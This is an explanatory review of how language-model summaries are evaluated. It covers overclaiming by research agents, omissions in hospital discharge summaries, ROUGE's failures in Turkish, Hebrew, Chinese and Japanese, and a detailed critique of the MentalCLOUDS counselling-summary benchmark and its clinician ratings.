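Grawitch also tried the three prompts from the study on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. He used only one paper, so this is weak evidence that newer models have improved.

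*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined a related task, in which models search for and read many documents and then write a report. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence against it or limits on it. A judge model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. Across four sets of research questions, the judge found that 25% to 27% of conclusions were materially overstated for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

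Overclaiming hasn't disappeared, though this study is not a replication of the earlier one, because it uses a different task and measure. The three systems came in the same order on all four sets of questions, with a Claude model doing worse than an OpenAI model. In 2025, Claude had been the more cautious of the two. The earlier result is therefore a poor basis for choosing a current model for research reports.

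### Medicine: equal scores and unequal trust

In the Dutch hospital study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the main risk was leaving things out. A tool inside the hospital's record system used GPT-4o to write summaries for patients from 16 departments in April 2025, and nobody edited them. Two of eight clinicians rated each of the 292 pairs of AI and physician summaries without knowing which was which.

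| | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (median, out of 15) | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Average length | 124 words | 204 words |
| Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Trusted by neither reviewer | 3.1% | 0% |

Forty-three of the model's summaries were distrusted by at least one reviewer, compared with 13 of the physicians'. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of those left out the course of the illness or treatment, and nine left out the management plan.

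Omissions may not explain the whole difference in trust. The model's summaries were all of similar length, between 68 and 176 words, while the physicians' ranged from 40 to 966, so reviewers may have recognised the model's style and trusted its summaries less for that reason. Most scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room for the totals to differ.

The reviewers reported no invented content, but they had no access to the patients' full records. They could notice an implausible statement or a conflict between the two summaries, but they could easily have missed a plausible false detail. The correctness scores are therefore less informative than the completeness scores, because a reviewer could often see from the physician's version what the model had left out. The hospital currently requires physicians to check and edit the drafts, but the study doesn't show how many of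 these omissions they would notice.

### Whether specialised models do better

Baumgärtel and colleagues tested whether biomedical models summarise biomedical texts best. They compared 62 summarisation methods, from simple word counts to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each method summarised 1,000 abstracts from 20 journals. Twelve automatic metrics measured the summaries' word overlap and similarity in meaning with highlights written by each paper's authors, and their factual consistency with the abstract.

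General-purpose models took the top ten places. Mistral Small 3.2, a medium-sized model, came first. The small biomedical models did badly as a group, and OpenBioLLM was among the lowest-ranked methods. It also declined to summarise 20% of the abstracts, and MedLlama2, another biomedical model, declined about 10%. Every other method declined fewer than 6%.

One explanation is that training on biomedical text teaches a model the vocabulary but not how to summarise, and may even weaken skills it had before. The format of the training examples also matters. PEGASUS-PubMed, another of the lowest-ranked models, was trained to write abstracts from full biomedical papers, but here it had to turn an abstract into a few highlights.

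The advantage of general models over small biomedical ones is large enough to be credible, but the order near the top is much less certain. The metrics for factual consistency gave higher scores to methods that copy sentences, and their ranking barely correlated with that of a panel of three judge models (0.09). The panel's ranking agreed much better with the overall ranking (0.78). Eight human experts also rated summaries of 20 of the abstracts, but only from two of the best-ranked models, both Mistral, and two of the worst-ranked. On relevance, the Mistral models scored about 4.1 out of 5 and the other two about 1.5. The experts could not distinguish between the Mistral models and saw no summaries by GPT-5 or Claude, so their ratings don't test whether a medium-sized model really beat the larger ones.

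## What changes when the language changes

Suppose a model averages 0.40 on ROUGE-1 for English articles and 0.25 for Turkish ones. The model may write worse summaries in Turkish, or its Turkish summaries may be just as good and ROUGE may miss more of the matching words. Both explanations could be partly true, and the scores alone can't separate them.

If Turkish readers rate the Turkish summaries as highly as English readers rate the English ones, the problem is probably the metric. But raters in one country may be stricter than raters in another, so even this comparison is rough. It is safer to compare several models within one language, because a metric that misses Turkish matches will miss them for every model.

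### Where one word ends and the next begins

The same paraphrase can get very different ROUGE scores in two languages. The two Turkish sentences below mean roughly the same as the English ones, and the last row splits the Turkish words into stems and endings.

| | Reference | Summary | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Work stress is disrupting her sleep | Her sleep is disrupted by work stress | 0.77 |
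| Turkish, whole words | İş stresi uykusunu bozuyor | İş stresinden uykusu bozuluyor | 0.25 |
| Turkish, split words | İş stres-i uyku-su-nu boz-uyor | İş stres-i-nden uyku-su boz-ul-uyor | 0.82 |

In English, the six-word reference and the seven-word summary share five words, so F1 is 10/13. Turkish expresses "by", "her" and the passive through endings, so three of the four words change slightly and ROUGE counts each as a complete mismatch. Only "iş" (work) matches, which makes F1 2/8. After the words are split into pieces, seven pieces match out of eight and nine, and F1 is 14/17.

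Turkish also negates a verb with an ending. "İş stresi uykusunu bozmuyor" means that work stress is *not* disrupting her sleep, but it shares three of its four words with the reference and scores 0.75. This is the same problem as the missing "denies", and splitting the words wouldn't solve it.

Chinese, Japanese and Thai raise a different problem because they are written without spaces between words. A program that splits text at spaces treats a whole Chinese clause as one word, so two clauses match only if they are identical. Splitting the text into single characters avoids this but creates accidental matches, such as the first character shared by the Chinese words for "telephone" (电话) and "film" (电影). Word segmentation programs can find the word boundaries, but different programs sometimes split the same text differently, so two papers may report different ROUGE scores for the same summaries.

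Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) warn in *Beyond N-Grams* that common versions of ROUGE filter out characters from non-Latin scripts. According to its documentation, TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, a Python version, imitates Google's program and by default replaces all "non-alpha-numeric" characters with spaces. Google's program keeps only digits and unaccented Latin letters at this step.

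If a Japanese reference reads "SSRIを開始" (start the SSRI, a type of antidepressant) and the summary reads "SSRIを中止" (stop the SSRI), removing the Japanese characters reduces both to "ssri", and the summary gets a perfect score. If neither text contains any Latin letters or digits, the score is zero however good the summary is. Users can supply their own word splitter, but they have to know that they need one. The optional stemming in Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022) doesn't help, because it removes English endings such as "ing" and "ment".

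### How well metrics agree with readers

Early studies of metrics outside English were small. According to Mondshine and colleagues, a 2024 study by Forde and colleagues covered only three languages, and two other studies used 90 and 150 summaries per language. Mondshine and colleagues estimated that about 400 summaries per language were needed to detect a correlation reliably.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now obsolete, summarise news articles in eight languages. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 4 for coherence and completeness (coverage). The scores in a first attempt were too similar to be useful, so the researchers damaged a third of the summaries, for example by swapping names or inserting an unrelated sentence. The correlations between metric scores and human ratings therefore partly show whether a metric detects damaged text, which is easier than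 ranking two good summaries.

The table gives Pearson correlations with the human scores, where 0 means no linear relationship. "Pieces" means that a program first split the text into frequent word fragments, using a vocabulary learned from many languages. COMET is a translation metric trained on human ratings, and here it compared each summary with a reference.

| | Coherence: ROUGE-L | Coherence: ROUGE-L, pieces | Completeness: ROUGE-L | Completeness: ROUGE-L, pieces | Completeness: COMET |
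|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Yoruba | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Turkish | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Arabic | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Hebrew | −0.26 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Ukrainian | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

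The most striking change is in Hebrew, where ROUGE's correlation with coherence rose from −0.26 to 0.46 when only the word splitting changed. Hebrew attaches "and", "in" and "the" to the following word, so "and in the house" is a single written word. This explains why ROUGE misses matches in Hebrew, but not why the correlation was negative, meaning that more coherent summaries tended to score lower.

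Mondshine and colleagues conclude that ROUGE is especially poor for languages such as Hebrew and Arabic, which fuse several units of meaning into one word. But only Hebrew gave a negative result. In Arabic, ROUGE-L's correlations were weakly positive, and splitting the words barely changed them. Across the seven languages other than Hebrew, splitting lowered the average correlation slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15 for coherence and from 0.12 to 0.11 for completeness.

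The Hebrew ratings also look odd. The paper reports an average coherence score of 3.8 with a standard deviation of 1.1, but on a scale from 1 to 4, the standard deviation for that average can be at most about 0.8. Either the Hebrew raters used a different scale or the table contains an error, so another study should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

Turkish doesn't fit the simple argument about endings either. ROUGE-L scores matched readers' judgements of coherence much better in Turkish (0.34) than in Chinese (0.10), where words hardly change their form. Missed matches lower the scores, but if they lower every summary's score by a similar amount, the ranking can stay the same. A low average ROUGE score in a language therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ROUGE ranks summaries poorly in it.

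Pooling languages can create a correlation that neither language has on its own. For chrF, a metric that matches short sequences of characters, the correlation with coherence was 0.09 in Arabic and −0.21 in Hebrew. Pooling the two languages gave −0.46. The likely reason is that the languages had different averages. Readers gave the Hebrew summaries an average coherence score of 3.8, against 2.6 for the Arabic ones. If chrF scores were lower in Hebrew, the pooled data would show a strong negative relationship even if chrF ranked the summaries within each language fairly well. The same can happen in any multilingual benchmark that pools its languages before calculating how well a metric agrees with readers' scores.

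The Japanese results are the least certain because a single worker supplied all 188 ratings. COMET's average correlation for completeness was higher than ROUGE-L's, but its correlations were still weak, between 0.06 and 0.25. Gemini 1.0 Pro was no better as a judge, with a correlation of 0.00 in Hebrew and 0.20 at most.

*SteerEval* (Casola, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on more than 2,600 rated summaries in each of five languages. Raters had answered yes or no to six questions about each summary, such as whether it was grammatical and whether it captured the main ideas. The researchers asked some models directly for a score. With others they used GPTScore, which tells a model to write a good summary and then calculates the probability the model assigns to the summary under test. The table shows correlations averaged over the six questions.

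| | German | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B, asked for a score | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTScore | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| COMET | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

German has the lowest correlation in every row, although far more training text is available in German than in Vietnamese. The amount of training text is therefore a poor guide to which languages a judge will work well in. But the German summaries may also have been closer to one another in quality, which would lower the correlations.

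COMET is much smaller than the other two models, but it had an advantage because it used a reference summary. It could score only summaries that had a reference, so its row isn't strictly comparable. All the judges were small open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest was no better overall than the 8-billion-parameter one. The results therefore don't show how well the strongest current models judge summaries in these languages. Writing the judge's instructions in the summary's language instead of English gave no consistent benefit.

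Casola and colleagues also tried to improve the metrics by changing the models' internal calculations. They ran 500 sentences through each model in English and in translation, and took the difference between the model's average internal representations of the two versions. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's representations while it scored a summary, a technique called steering. Most gains were small. Using one average difference for all five languages raised the Llama correlations in the table by at most 0.012, and COMET's by at most 0.037.

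The method was based on the idea that models work internally in something close to English, and that poor alignment with English makes them worse judges. The results don't clearly support this, because the best multiple was consistently negative, which by the paper's formula pushes the representations away from English. Steering may help slightly for a reason that nobody has identified yet.

### Comparing models in several languages

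*An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* tested whether models can read a document in one language and summarise it in another. It covered news, encyclopedia articles, dialogues, how-to guides and technology in English, Czech, German, French, Chinese and Ukrainian. All 18 models tested, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, now have successors.

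A model can fail a summarisation test by answering in the wrong language. A summary in the wrong language shares hardly any words with the reference, so it lowers the average ROUGE score even if its content is right. Llama 2 7B wrote in the requested language only 82% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 19,500 examples raised the figure to 99%. Most of the other models were already above 94%.

Fine-tuning also raised ROUGE scores greatly, but it seems to have made the summaries less faithful. For the last column, people checked 100 summaries from each model for events that the document didn't support.

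| | ROUGE-1 (× 100) | Relevance, judged by GPT-4o (out of 5) | Summaries with invented events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, not fine-tuned | 25.7 | 4.75 | 8% |
| Vicuna 13B, before fine-tuning | 22.9 | 4.52 | 12% |
| Vicuna 13B, after | 38.0 | 4.66 | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B, before fine-tuning | 21.5 | 4.50 | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B, after | 37.7 | 4.72 | 23% |

After fine-tuning, both small models beat GPT-4 by about 12 points on ROUGE, but they invented events at least twice as often. According to the study, the likely cause, as with XSum, is training summaries that contain facts missing from the documents. An increase from 12 to 17 in 100 could be chance, but both models changed in the same direction. Errors of detail also increased in both, though wrong names became rarer.

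The best fine-tuned model depended on the language. Vicuna 13B did best on English and Czech documents, and Qwen 14B did best on German and Chinese ones. Three models from Chinese developers did well when the summary was in Chinese. A buyer who needs German summaries could therefore choose badly from an average over six languages. However, these rankings rely on automatic scores, and humans checked only 100 summaries across 32 language pairs, which is far too few to confirm them.

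The study also cut every document to 3,600 tokens. The same text usually takes more tokens in a language that was rare in the model's training data, so a long Ukrainian article may lose more of its ending than an English one of the same length. The model's summary would then be worse for a reason unrelated to its ability in Ukrainian.

*MÖVE* tests every model only in German. Dalerci and colleagues report that German public bodies often choose models based on media coverage, or assume that a German company's model must be better at German. In the benchmark, no model was best on every task, larger models were not reliably better, and the best at summarisation, Mistral Large 3, came from a French company. Testing only in German suits a German ministry, but it can't show whether a model is worse in German than in English.

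### What translated tests hide

Languages are easier to compare when the documents are the same in each. Translation makes this possible and is much cheaper than collecting new documents and ratings. *Rethinking Efficient Multilingual Text Summarization Meta-Evaluation* (2024) translated an English set of rated summaries into 30 languages. To check the quality of the translations, it translated the texts back into English and tested whether the metrics still gave consistent results.

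On the translated texts, metrics based on language models generally agreed with the human ratings better than word matching did. Translating everything into English before scoring worked best. But these texts had started out in English, so translating them back may have undone the first translation. The method might work less well on articles originally written in Thai or Finnish.

The check also can't reveal what is missing from the collection. A well-translated American news article still has an American subject and puts its main facts at the top. Dalerci and colleagues make a similar objection to general tests of knowledge. Translating questions about American law into German doesn't make them relevant to a German official. Some developers have instead started from local material, such as Korean licensing exams and Turkish school curricula.

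The gap can be larger for conversations. The dialogue part of the many-to-many study used three English datasets in which people had translated only the summaries. A model that scores well on it can write a German summary of an English conversation, but may never have been tested on a German one. MSumBench translated whole conversations into Chinese, but translated speech may lack the dropped subjects, hints and regional expressions that make real Chinese conversations hard to summarise.

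Even the topics of a counselling session differ between countries. An American client may worry about reaching an insurance deductible, while a German client may be waiting for a public insurer to approve more sessions. Even a perfect translation of the American session wouldn't test whether a model recognises that the approval belongs in the note.

European Union laws are a partial exception, because they have official versions and summaries in 24 languages. Evaluators can use these to hold the content constant without translating anything themselves. But legal texts follow strict conventions, so good results on them are weak evidence of how well a model summarises speech.

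### Psychiatric notes in Japanese

In *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (2026), Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues worked entirely in Japanese to compare notes by physicians and language models. They wrote two fictional cases, one of depression and one of schizophrenia, with help from GPT-4o. Thirty-five psychiatrists and 24 internists each wrote a first consultation note for both cases, producing 118 notes. The abstract gives a total of 134, which probably includes 16 notes by the models.

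The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and two smaller ones that can run on a local computer. Each wrote one set of notes in the role of a psychiatrist and another as an internist. Both physicians and models could add missing information or correct anything unnatural in the case, so the study can't measure faithfulness.

The models' notes were longer and more repetitive than the physicians'. For every model, a randomly chosen note was longer than a randomly chosen physician's note at least 93% of the time. Psychiatrists and internists wrote in clearly different styles, but telling a model which role to play made little difference.

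Psychiatrists used the most varied vocabulary for a depressed state. Arihisa and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when a writer spreads their choices over more expressions. Psychiatrists scored 3.21, models in the psychiatrist role 2.65 and internists 2.00. The difference between psychiatrists and models is less certain here than in repetition, because there were so few notes by models. When the researchers drew equally small samples of physicians' notes, the models' variety of wording mostly fell within the physicians' range, but the models still differed on several measures of repetition.

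A program found the word boundaries before ROUGE-L and the other scores were calculated. Even so, neither ROUGE-L nor BERTScore clearly separated the physicians' notes from the models'. Notes about the same case share a diagnosis and many symptoms, which probably gives them similar scores on both metrics. A count of the edits needed to turn one note into another did separate the two groups, but mostly because the models' notes were much longer.

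"Suicidal ideation" was among the ten most characteristic terms in the notes on depression for both groups of physicians, but for neither group of models. "Family" came first for the models. The models may still have mentioned the risk of suicide, because a term's rank depends on how often it appears relative to the others, and stating the risk clearly but only once in a long note would give the term a low rank. Someone would have to read the notes to find out, and the study didn't include clinical ratings.

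Arihisa and colleagues also point out that Japanese psychiatric notes often leave out knowledge that clinicians share, so a short note may be complete for the colleague who will read it. A checklist that requires every finding under its own heading, as some American formats do, would give that note a low score for coverage and might score a long, repetitive note by a model higher.

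## A benchmark of counselling-session summaries: MentalCLOUDS

Therapists write session notes mainly so that they, or a colleague who takes over the case, can continue where the last session ended. *Counseling Summarization using Mental Health Knowledge Guided Utterance Filtering* (Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) lists the content that matters for continuity of care and treatment planning: the problem that brought the client in, symptoms and diagnosis, past and current treatment, mental state and risk, and other relevant history. The usual argument for automating these notes is that taking them during a session distracts the therapist from the client.

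According to *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Summarizing Mental Health Counseling* (Adhikary, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024), lawyers can cite a client's history in court as the client's own evidence, but not the therapist's interpretation of it. A summary therefore has to keep the two separate. Suppose a client says that he hasn't called his friends since his divorce, and the therapist suspects that he is afraid of rejection. If the summary reads "Client avoids his friends because he fears rejection", a later reader can't tell that the fear was the therapist's suspicion rather than something the client reported.

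A good note also records what the client denied. "Denies suicidal thoughts" shows the next therapist that somebody asked and the client said no. If the note doesn't mention suicide, the question may never have come up. The note should also name the techniques used, such as cognitive behavioural therapy (changing unhelpful thoughts and habits) or motivational interviewing (helping clients find their own reasons to change), and describe how the client responded to them.

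This information is harder to find in a counselling session than in most medical consultations. Patients usually tell a doctor what is wrong straight away, but a therapist often has to draw it out slowly, in between small talk and reassurance. Srivastava and colleagues built a program called ConSum to deal with this. It discards small talk and uses a standard depression questionnaire to help select the remaining utterances, then passes them to a fine-tuned version of T5, an older language model. On counselling sessions, ConSum scored 45.4 on ROUGE-1 and ordinary T5 scored 31.4. On medical conversations translated from Chinese, T5 did better, scoring 71.7 to ConSum's 37.1. The medical reference summaries consist of sentences copied from the conversation, so discarding utterances probably hurt ConSum's score especially badly there.

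### From YouTube videos to three summaries per session

The counselling transcripts come from HOPE, a dataset that Malhotra, Waheed and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Speaker and Time-aware Joint Contextual Learning for Dialogue-act Classification in Counselling Conversations*. They found hardly any public counselling sessions, mainly because sessions contain sensitive personal information, so they collected counselling videos from YouTube. They transcribed the videos with speech recognition software and corrected the errors, which gave them 212 sessions with about 12,900 utterances. They don't say whether the clients were real or played by actors.

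Srivastava and colleagues turned HOPE into a summarisation dataset called MEMO. They added one reference summary per session and gave each utterance one of four labels:

- *symptom and history*, such as "Ever since I moved into the apartment I have been feeling anxious"
- *patient discovery*, which covers the therapist's efforts to draw the client out and much of what the client says in reply
- *reflecting*, in which the therapist reflects the client's story back or uses an imagined situation to explore it
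- *discussion filler*, such as "Good morning!" or "Ummm"

Adhikary and colleagues took 191 of these sessions and added three aspect-based summaries to each, one for every label except filler. The resulting dataset, MentalCLOUDS, has 131 sessions for training, 21 for adjusting the models and 39 for testing. The test sessions average 52 utterances, of which only seven or eight are labelled symptom and history, and more than half are labelled patient discovery.

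The labels may have made it harder to test whether a model records denials. MEMO gives the therapist's question "Any drug or alcohol use?" as an example of patient discovery. The people who wrote the history summaries concentrated on utterances labelled as symptom and history, so they could easily have passed over this question and the client's "no". A model that correctly recorded the denial in the history would then score lower on ROUGE, because those words wouldn't be in the reference summary.

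The older MEMO references also vary in quality. *Knowledge Planning in Large Language Models for Domain-Aligned Counseling Summarization* (Srivastava, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) prints one that retells the session more or less in order. It includes the sentence "Patient wants to but just doesn't feel like meeting the man" but never says beforehand who the man is. The paper also reports that experts sometimes considered a model's summary better than the reference. Mental health experts checked the new MentalCLOUDS references, but there is no published rating of their quality.

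### MentalLlama leads on ROUGE

Adhikary and colleagues tested 11 open models, all now obsolete, with up to about 7 billion parameters. Two of them, MentalLlama (based on Llama 2) and MentalBART (based on BART), had further training on mental health data. A table of running times lists ten of the models as fine-tuned on MentalCLOUDS, but the conclusions describe Mistral, a general model, as "out-of-the-box", so it isn't entirely clear how much training each model received.

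These are the ROUGE-1 scores for seven of the models. The other four (T5, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2) all averaged below 20.

| | Symptom and history | Patient discovery | Reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MentalLlama | 30.9 | 31.0 | 39.5 |
| Llama 2 | 23.5 | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| MentalBART | 28.0 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| BART | 16.3 | 26.7 | 18.1 |
| Mistral | 25.4 | 27.5 | 38.3 |
| Flan-T5 | 24.8 | 24.4 | 30.2 |
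| GPT-J | 17.9 | 28.9 | 23.7 |

MentalLlama scored highest on eight of the nine combinations of ROUGE version and aspect, and GPT-J scored highest on the other, ROUGE-2 for patient discovery. Both mental health models also beat their general counterparts on every aspect, MentalLlama by 5 to 8 points and MentalBART by 3 to 16. This looks like good evidence that training on mental health text helps.

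The advantage nearly disappears when the models summarise the whole session. Srivastava, Joshi and colleagues tested some of the same models on MEMO's general summaries, where MentalLlama scored 47.9 on ROUGE-1, Llama 2 scored 47.2 and Mistral 46.7. Mental health training may help a model separate the three aspects, or the two experiments may have prepared the models differently. Either way, the seven-point gap on summaries of the separate aspects was a poor predictor of the gap on whole-session summaries, even though the sessions came from the same collection.

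Adhikary and colleagues also concluded that decoder-only models, which use a single network to read and write, did better than encoder-decoder models, which use one network for each. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a systematic review, repeats this conclusion. But the successful decoder-only models, MentalLlama and Mistral, had about 7 billion parameters, while the encoder-decoder models, BART and T5, were tested in small versions. The small decoder-only models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, were among the worst, so size explains the results at least as well as architecture does.

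### Scores that cannot be right

Some of the published scores contain errors, which a reader can detect without the data. For a single summary, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average. This remains true after averaging over all the test summaries:

average F1 ≤ (average precision + average recall) / 2.

A model's average F1 therefore can't be higher than both its average precision and its average recall. In the journal article's tables, seven of the 132 F1 scores are higher than both. For example, MentalLlama's ROUGE-L scores for symptom and history are 27.73 for precision, 27.30 for recall and 29.55 for F1. All seven are from MentalLlama, Mistral or Llama 2, and the same values appear in the preprint from February 2024.

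Some results in the text also don't match the tables. The text says Mistral trails MentalLlama by 0.90 points on ROUGE-2 for symptom and history, but the scores in the table are 7.19 and 7.28, a difference of 0.09. The text also says MentalLlama has the highest BERTScore for reflecting, but the table gives MentalBART 88.70 and MentalLlama 87.43.

All the ROUGE-1 scores pass the check, and MentalLlama's are the highest for every aspect, so the main automatic result probably holds. But the ROUGE-L scores for symptom and history are unreliable until the researchers recalculate them, because the three highest are impossible.

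### What five clinicians thought

Adhikary and colleagues chose MentalLlama, Mistral and MentalBART for a second evaluation because they had the best automatic scores. The raters were two clinical psychologists and three psychiatrists or other medical practitioners, each with more than ten years of experience. They rated the models' summaries of the 39 test sessions from 0 to 2 on six criteria, taken from a framework for judging whether a health care intervention is acceptable. They also recorded whether each summary had no hallucination, a minimal amount or an extensive amount ("too much hallucinated" in the preprint).

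| | Mistral | MentalLlama | MentalBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitude to the summary | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Ease of reading ("burden") | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| Fit with professional ethics | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| How well it can be understood | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Benefits against drawbacks | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Perceived effectiveness in a clinic | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Minimal hallucination (of 39) | 5.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
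| Extensive hallucination (of 39) | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ROUGE-1, average of three aspects | 30.4 | 33.8 | 30.8 |

Mistral tied with MentalLlama on two of the clinicians' six criteria, and its largest lead on the other four was 0.07, although the article reports that Mistral beat both mental health models on every criterion. The standard deviations of these ratings range from 0.22 to 0.51, and there were only 39 sessions, so the clinicians' preference for Mistral over MentalLlama could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that the clinicians rated the two about equally, even though MentalLlama was more than three points ahead on ROUGE-1.

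The ROUGE scores and the clinicians' ratings differ more clearly for MentalBART. It scored higher than Mistral on ROUGE-1 for two of the three aspects, but the clinicians put it last on all six criteria. They did so even though they had apparently helped to write the guidelines for the reference summaries, which might have led them to favour summaries resembling the references.

The hallucination results are easy to misread because the journal's table labels the counts as percentages. The clinicians found extensive hallucination in an average of 4.3 of Mistral's 39 summaries (11%), compared with 8% for MentalLlama and 5% for MentalBART. If minimal cases count too, the three models are almost equal, at 22% to 24%. Few clinics would accept notes if nearly a quarter of them contained something the client never said, though Adhikary and colleagues call these results "reliable performance".

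It is also odd that the model with the most extensive hallucinations got the best ratings. The six criteria may partly explain this. They cover how the clinicians felt about a summary, how easily they could read it and how well they thought it would work, but none directly measures whether anything important is missing or wrong. A fluent summary can score well on several of them even if it contains a serious error.

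### Nearly the same score, opposite conclusions

Mistral scored 0.90 for perceived effectiveness. In the MEMO study, experts used the same scale, where 0 meant not acceptable, 1 meant acceptable with modification and 2 meant acceptable for commercial use. If those meanings apply here, the clinicians thought that Mistral's summaries would usually need correcting before use.

Two raters gave ConSum almost the same score for perceived effectiveness, 0.94, which was also its average over all six criteria. Srivastava and colleagues treated anything from 0.70 to 1.40 as acceptable, and concluded that therapists could use the summaries. The company mpathic.ai, which took part in the study, recommended offering ConSum to its customers. Mistral averaged higher over the six criteria, at 1.15, yet Adhikary and colleagues concluded that none of the three models they tested was suitable for clinical use.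 The raters were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast shows how much such conclusions can depend on the threshold.

An example from the MEMO paper supports the stricter view. In one of ConSum's summaries, the patient "does not suffer from depression, anxiety nor use drugs", but a few sentences later "has been diagnosed with depression and anxiety". The summary does mention that a counsellor had sent the patient in for fear of self-harm. T5's summary of the same session mentions tiredness and weight loss but leaves out the referral and the reason for it.

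Neither study had its experts rate therapists' notes from ordinary practice on this scale, which would have made both studies easier to interpret. Mistral's 0.90 would be very poor if therapists' notes had scored 1.9, but only slightly worse than theirs if they had scored 1.1.

### What the summaries left out

The clinicians' comments are more useful than their scores. They describe four problems, all of which affect the purposes of a counselling note.

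First, the three aspects often overlapped. Parts of the therapist's interpretation appeared in the client's history, which could mislead the next therapist and cause legal problems. Second, the models didn't identify the type of therapy or the techniques used. When a therapist used motivational interviewing, for example, the summaries left out the main steps and their outcomes, which a human writer would have recorded.

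Third, the summaries left out important negative histories, such as what the client had said about suicide risk or substance use. Fourth, and most seriously, at least one summary omitted a suicide risk that was present. The models did better with medical histories and examinations than with the therapy itself.

Adhikary and colleagues don't say how often each problem occurred or in which models' summaries. They report "at least one" missed suicide risk. A single miss would be one in 117 summaries (three models and 39 sessions), but it could be a much higher proportion of the summaries of sessions in which a risk existed. To estimate that rate, they would have had to count those sessions. If only five of the 39 sessions involved a risk, one miss would be a 20% failure rate for that model.

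None of these problems is visible in the ROUGE scores or BERTScores. Srivastava and colleagues had already proposed a more specialised metric, Mental Health Information Capture, which is the ROUGE-1 score between a summary and all the utterances with a given label. It needs no reference summary and shows roughly which parts of the session a summary draws on. But it still counts shared words, so a missing "denies" would hardly change the score.

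### Eight models the clinicians never saw

Using ROUGE and BERTScore to choose three models saved the clinicians a great deal of reading, but it means the study can't show which of the 11 models they would have preferred. The automatic scores ranked the three finalists in a different order than the clinicians did, so selecting by those scores could also have eliminated a model the clinicians would have liked.

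Llama 2 is the most unfortunate omission. MentalLlama is Llama 2 with extra training, so comparing clinicians' ratings of the two models' summaries would have tested fairly directly whether mental health training makes summaries more useful or only closer to the references. The comparison with Mistral can't show this, because Mistral differs from MentalLlama in other ways too.

Each clinician judged three models on 39 sessions, or 117 sets of summaries. With about the same amount of reading, they could have judged all 11 models on ten sessions each. The ratings would have been less precise, but still precise enough to detect whether a model with a low ROUGE score was writing unusually good notes. The researchers could then have focused any further effort on the models the clinicians preferred.

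Adhikary and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested no models larger than about 7 billion parameters and no closed models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They covered only three aspects of a session, and the sessions were American. The study is therefore good evidence that automatic scores can differ from clinicians' judgements of counselling summaries, but it provides very little evidence of how well current models write them.

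### Where counselling conversations come from

Any newer benchmark is limited by the same shortage of real sessions. Public videos are easy to collect, but the people in them know that strangers will watch, and many are teaching demonstrations. Srivastava and colleagues also considered it unethical to build a commercial product on MEMO's public data, so they arranged to use a company's data instead. The alternatives to public videos are text chats with trained peer supporters and, increasingly, conversations written by language models.

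Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, compared ten counselling datasets, including these:

| | Client | Counsellor |
|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Person seeking support by text chat | Crowd worker trained in peer support |
| AnnoMI | Performer in a training video | Performer in a training video |
| PsyDial | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Real counsellor, edited |
| CACTUS | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
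| SimPsyDial | GPT-4 | A second copy of GPT-4 |
| PsychEval | GPT-5, from published case reports | GPT-5, from published case reports |

Gong and colleagues used a language model to label the emotion in every message and the counsellor's strategy, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. They then tracked the client's distress through each conversation. They used ESConv as their example of real support.

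In ESConv, 95% of conversations began with the client in a negative mood and 67% ended in a positive one. More of the conversations in SimPsyDial ended positively (84%), but far fewer did in two sets that Gong and colleagues generated with separate models playing client and counsellor (7% and 20%). In about half of the conversations in those two sets, the client's mood never changed between negative, neutral and positive.

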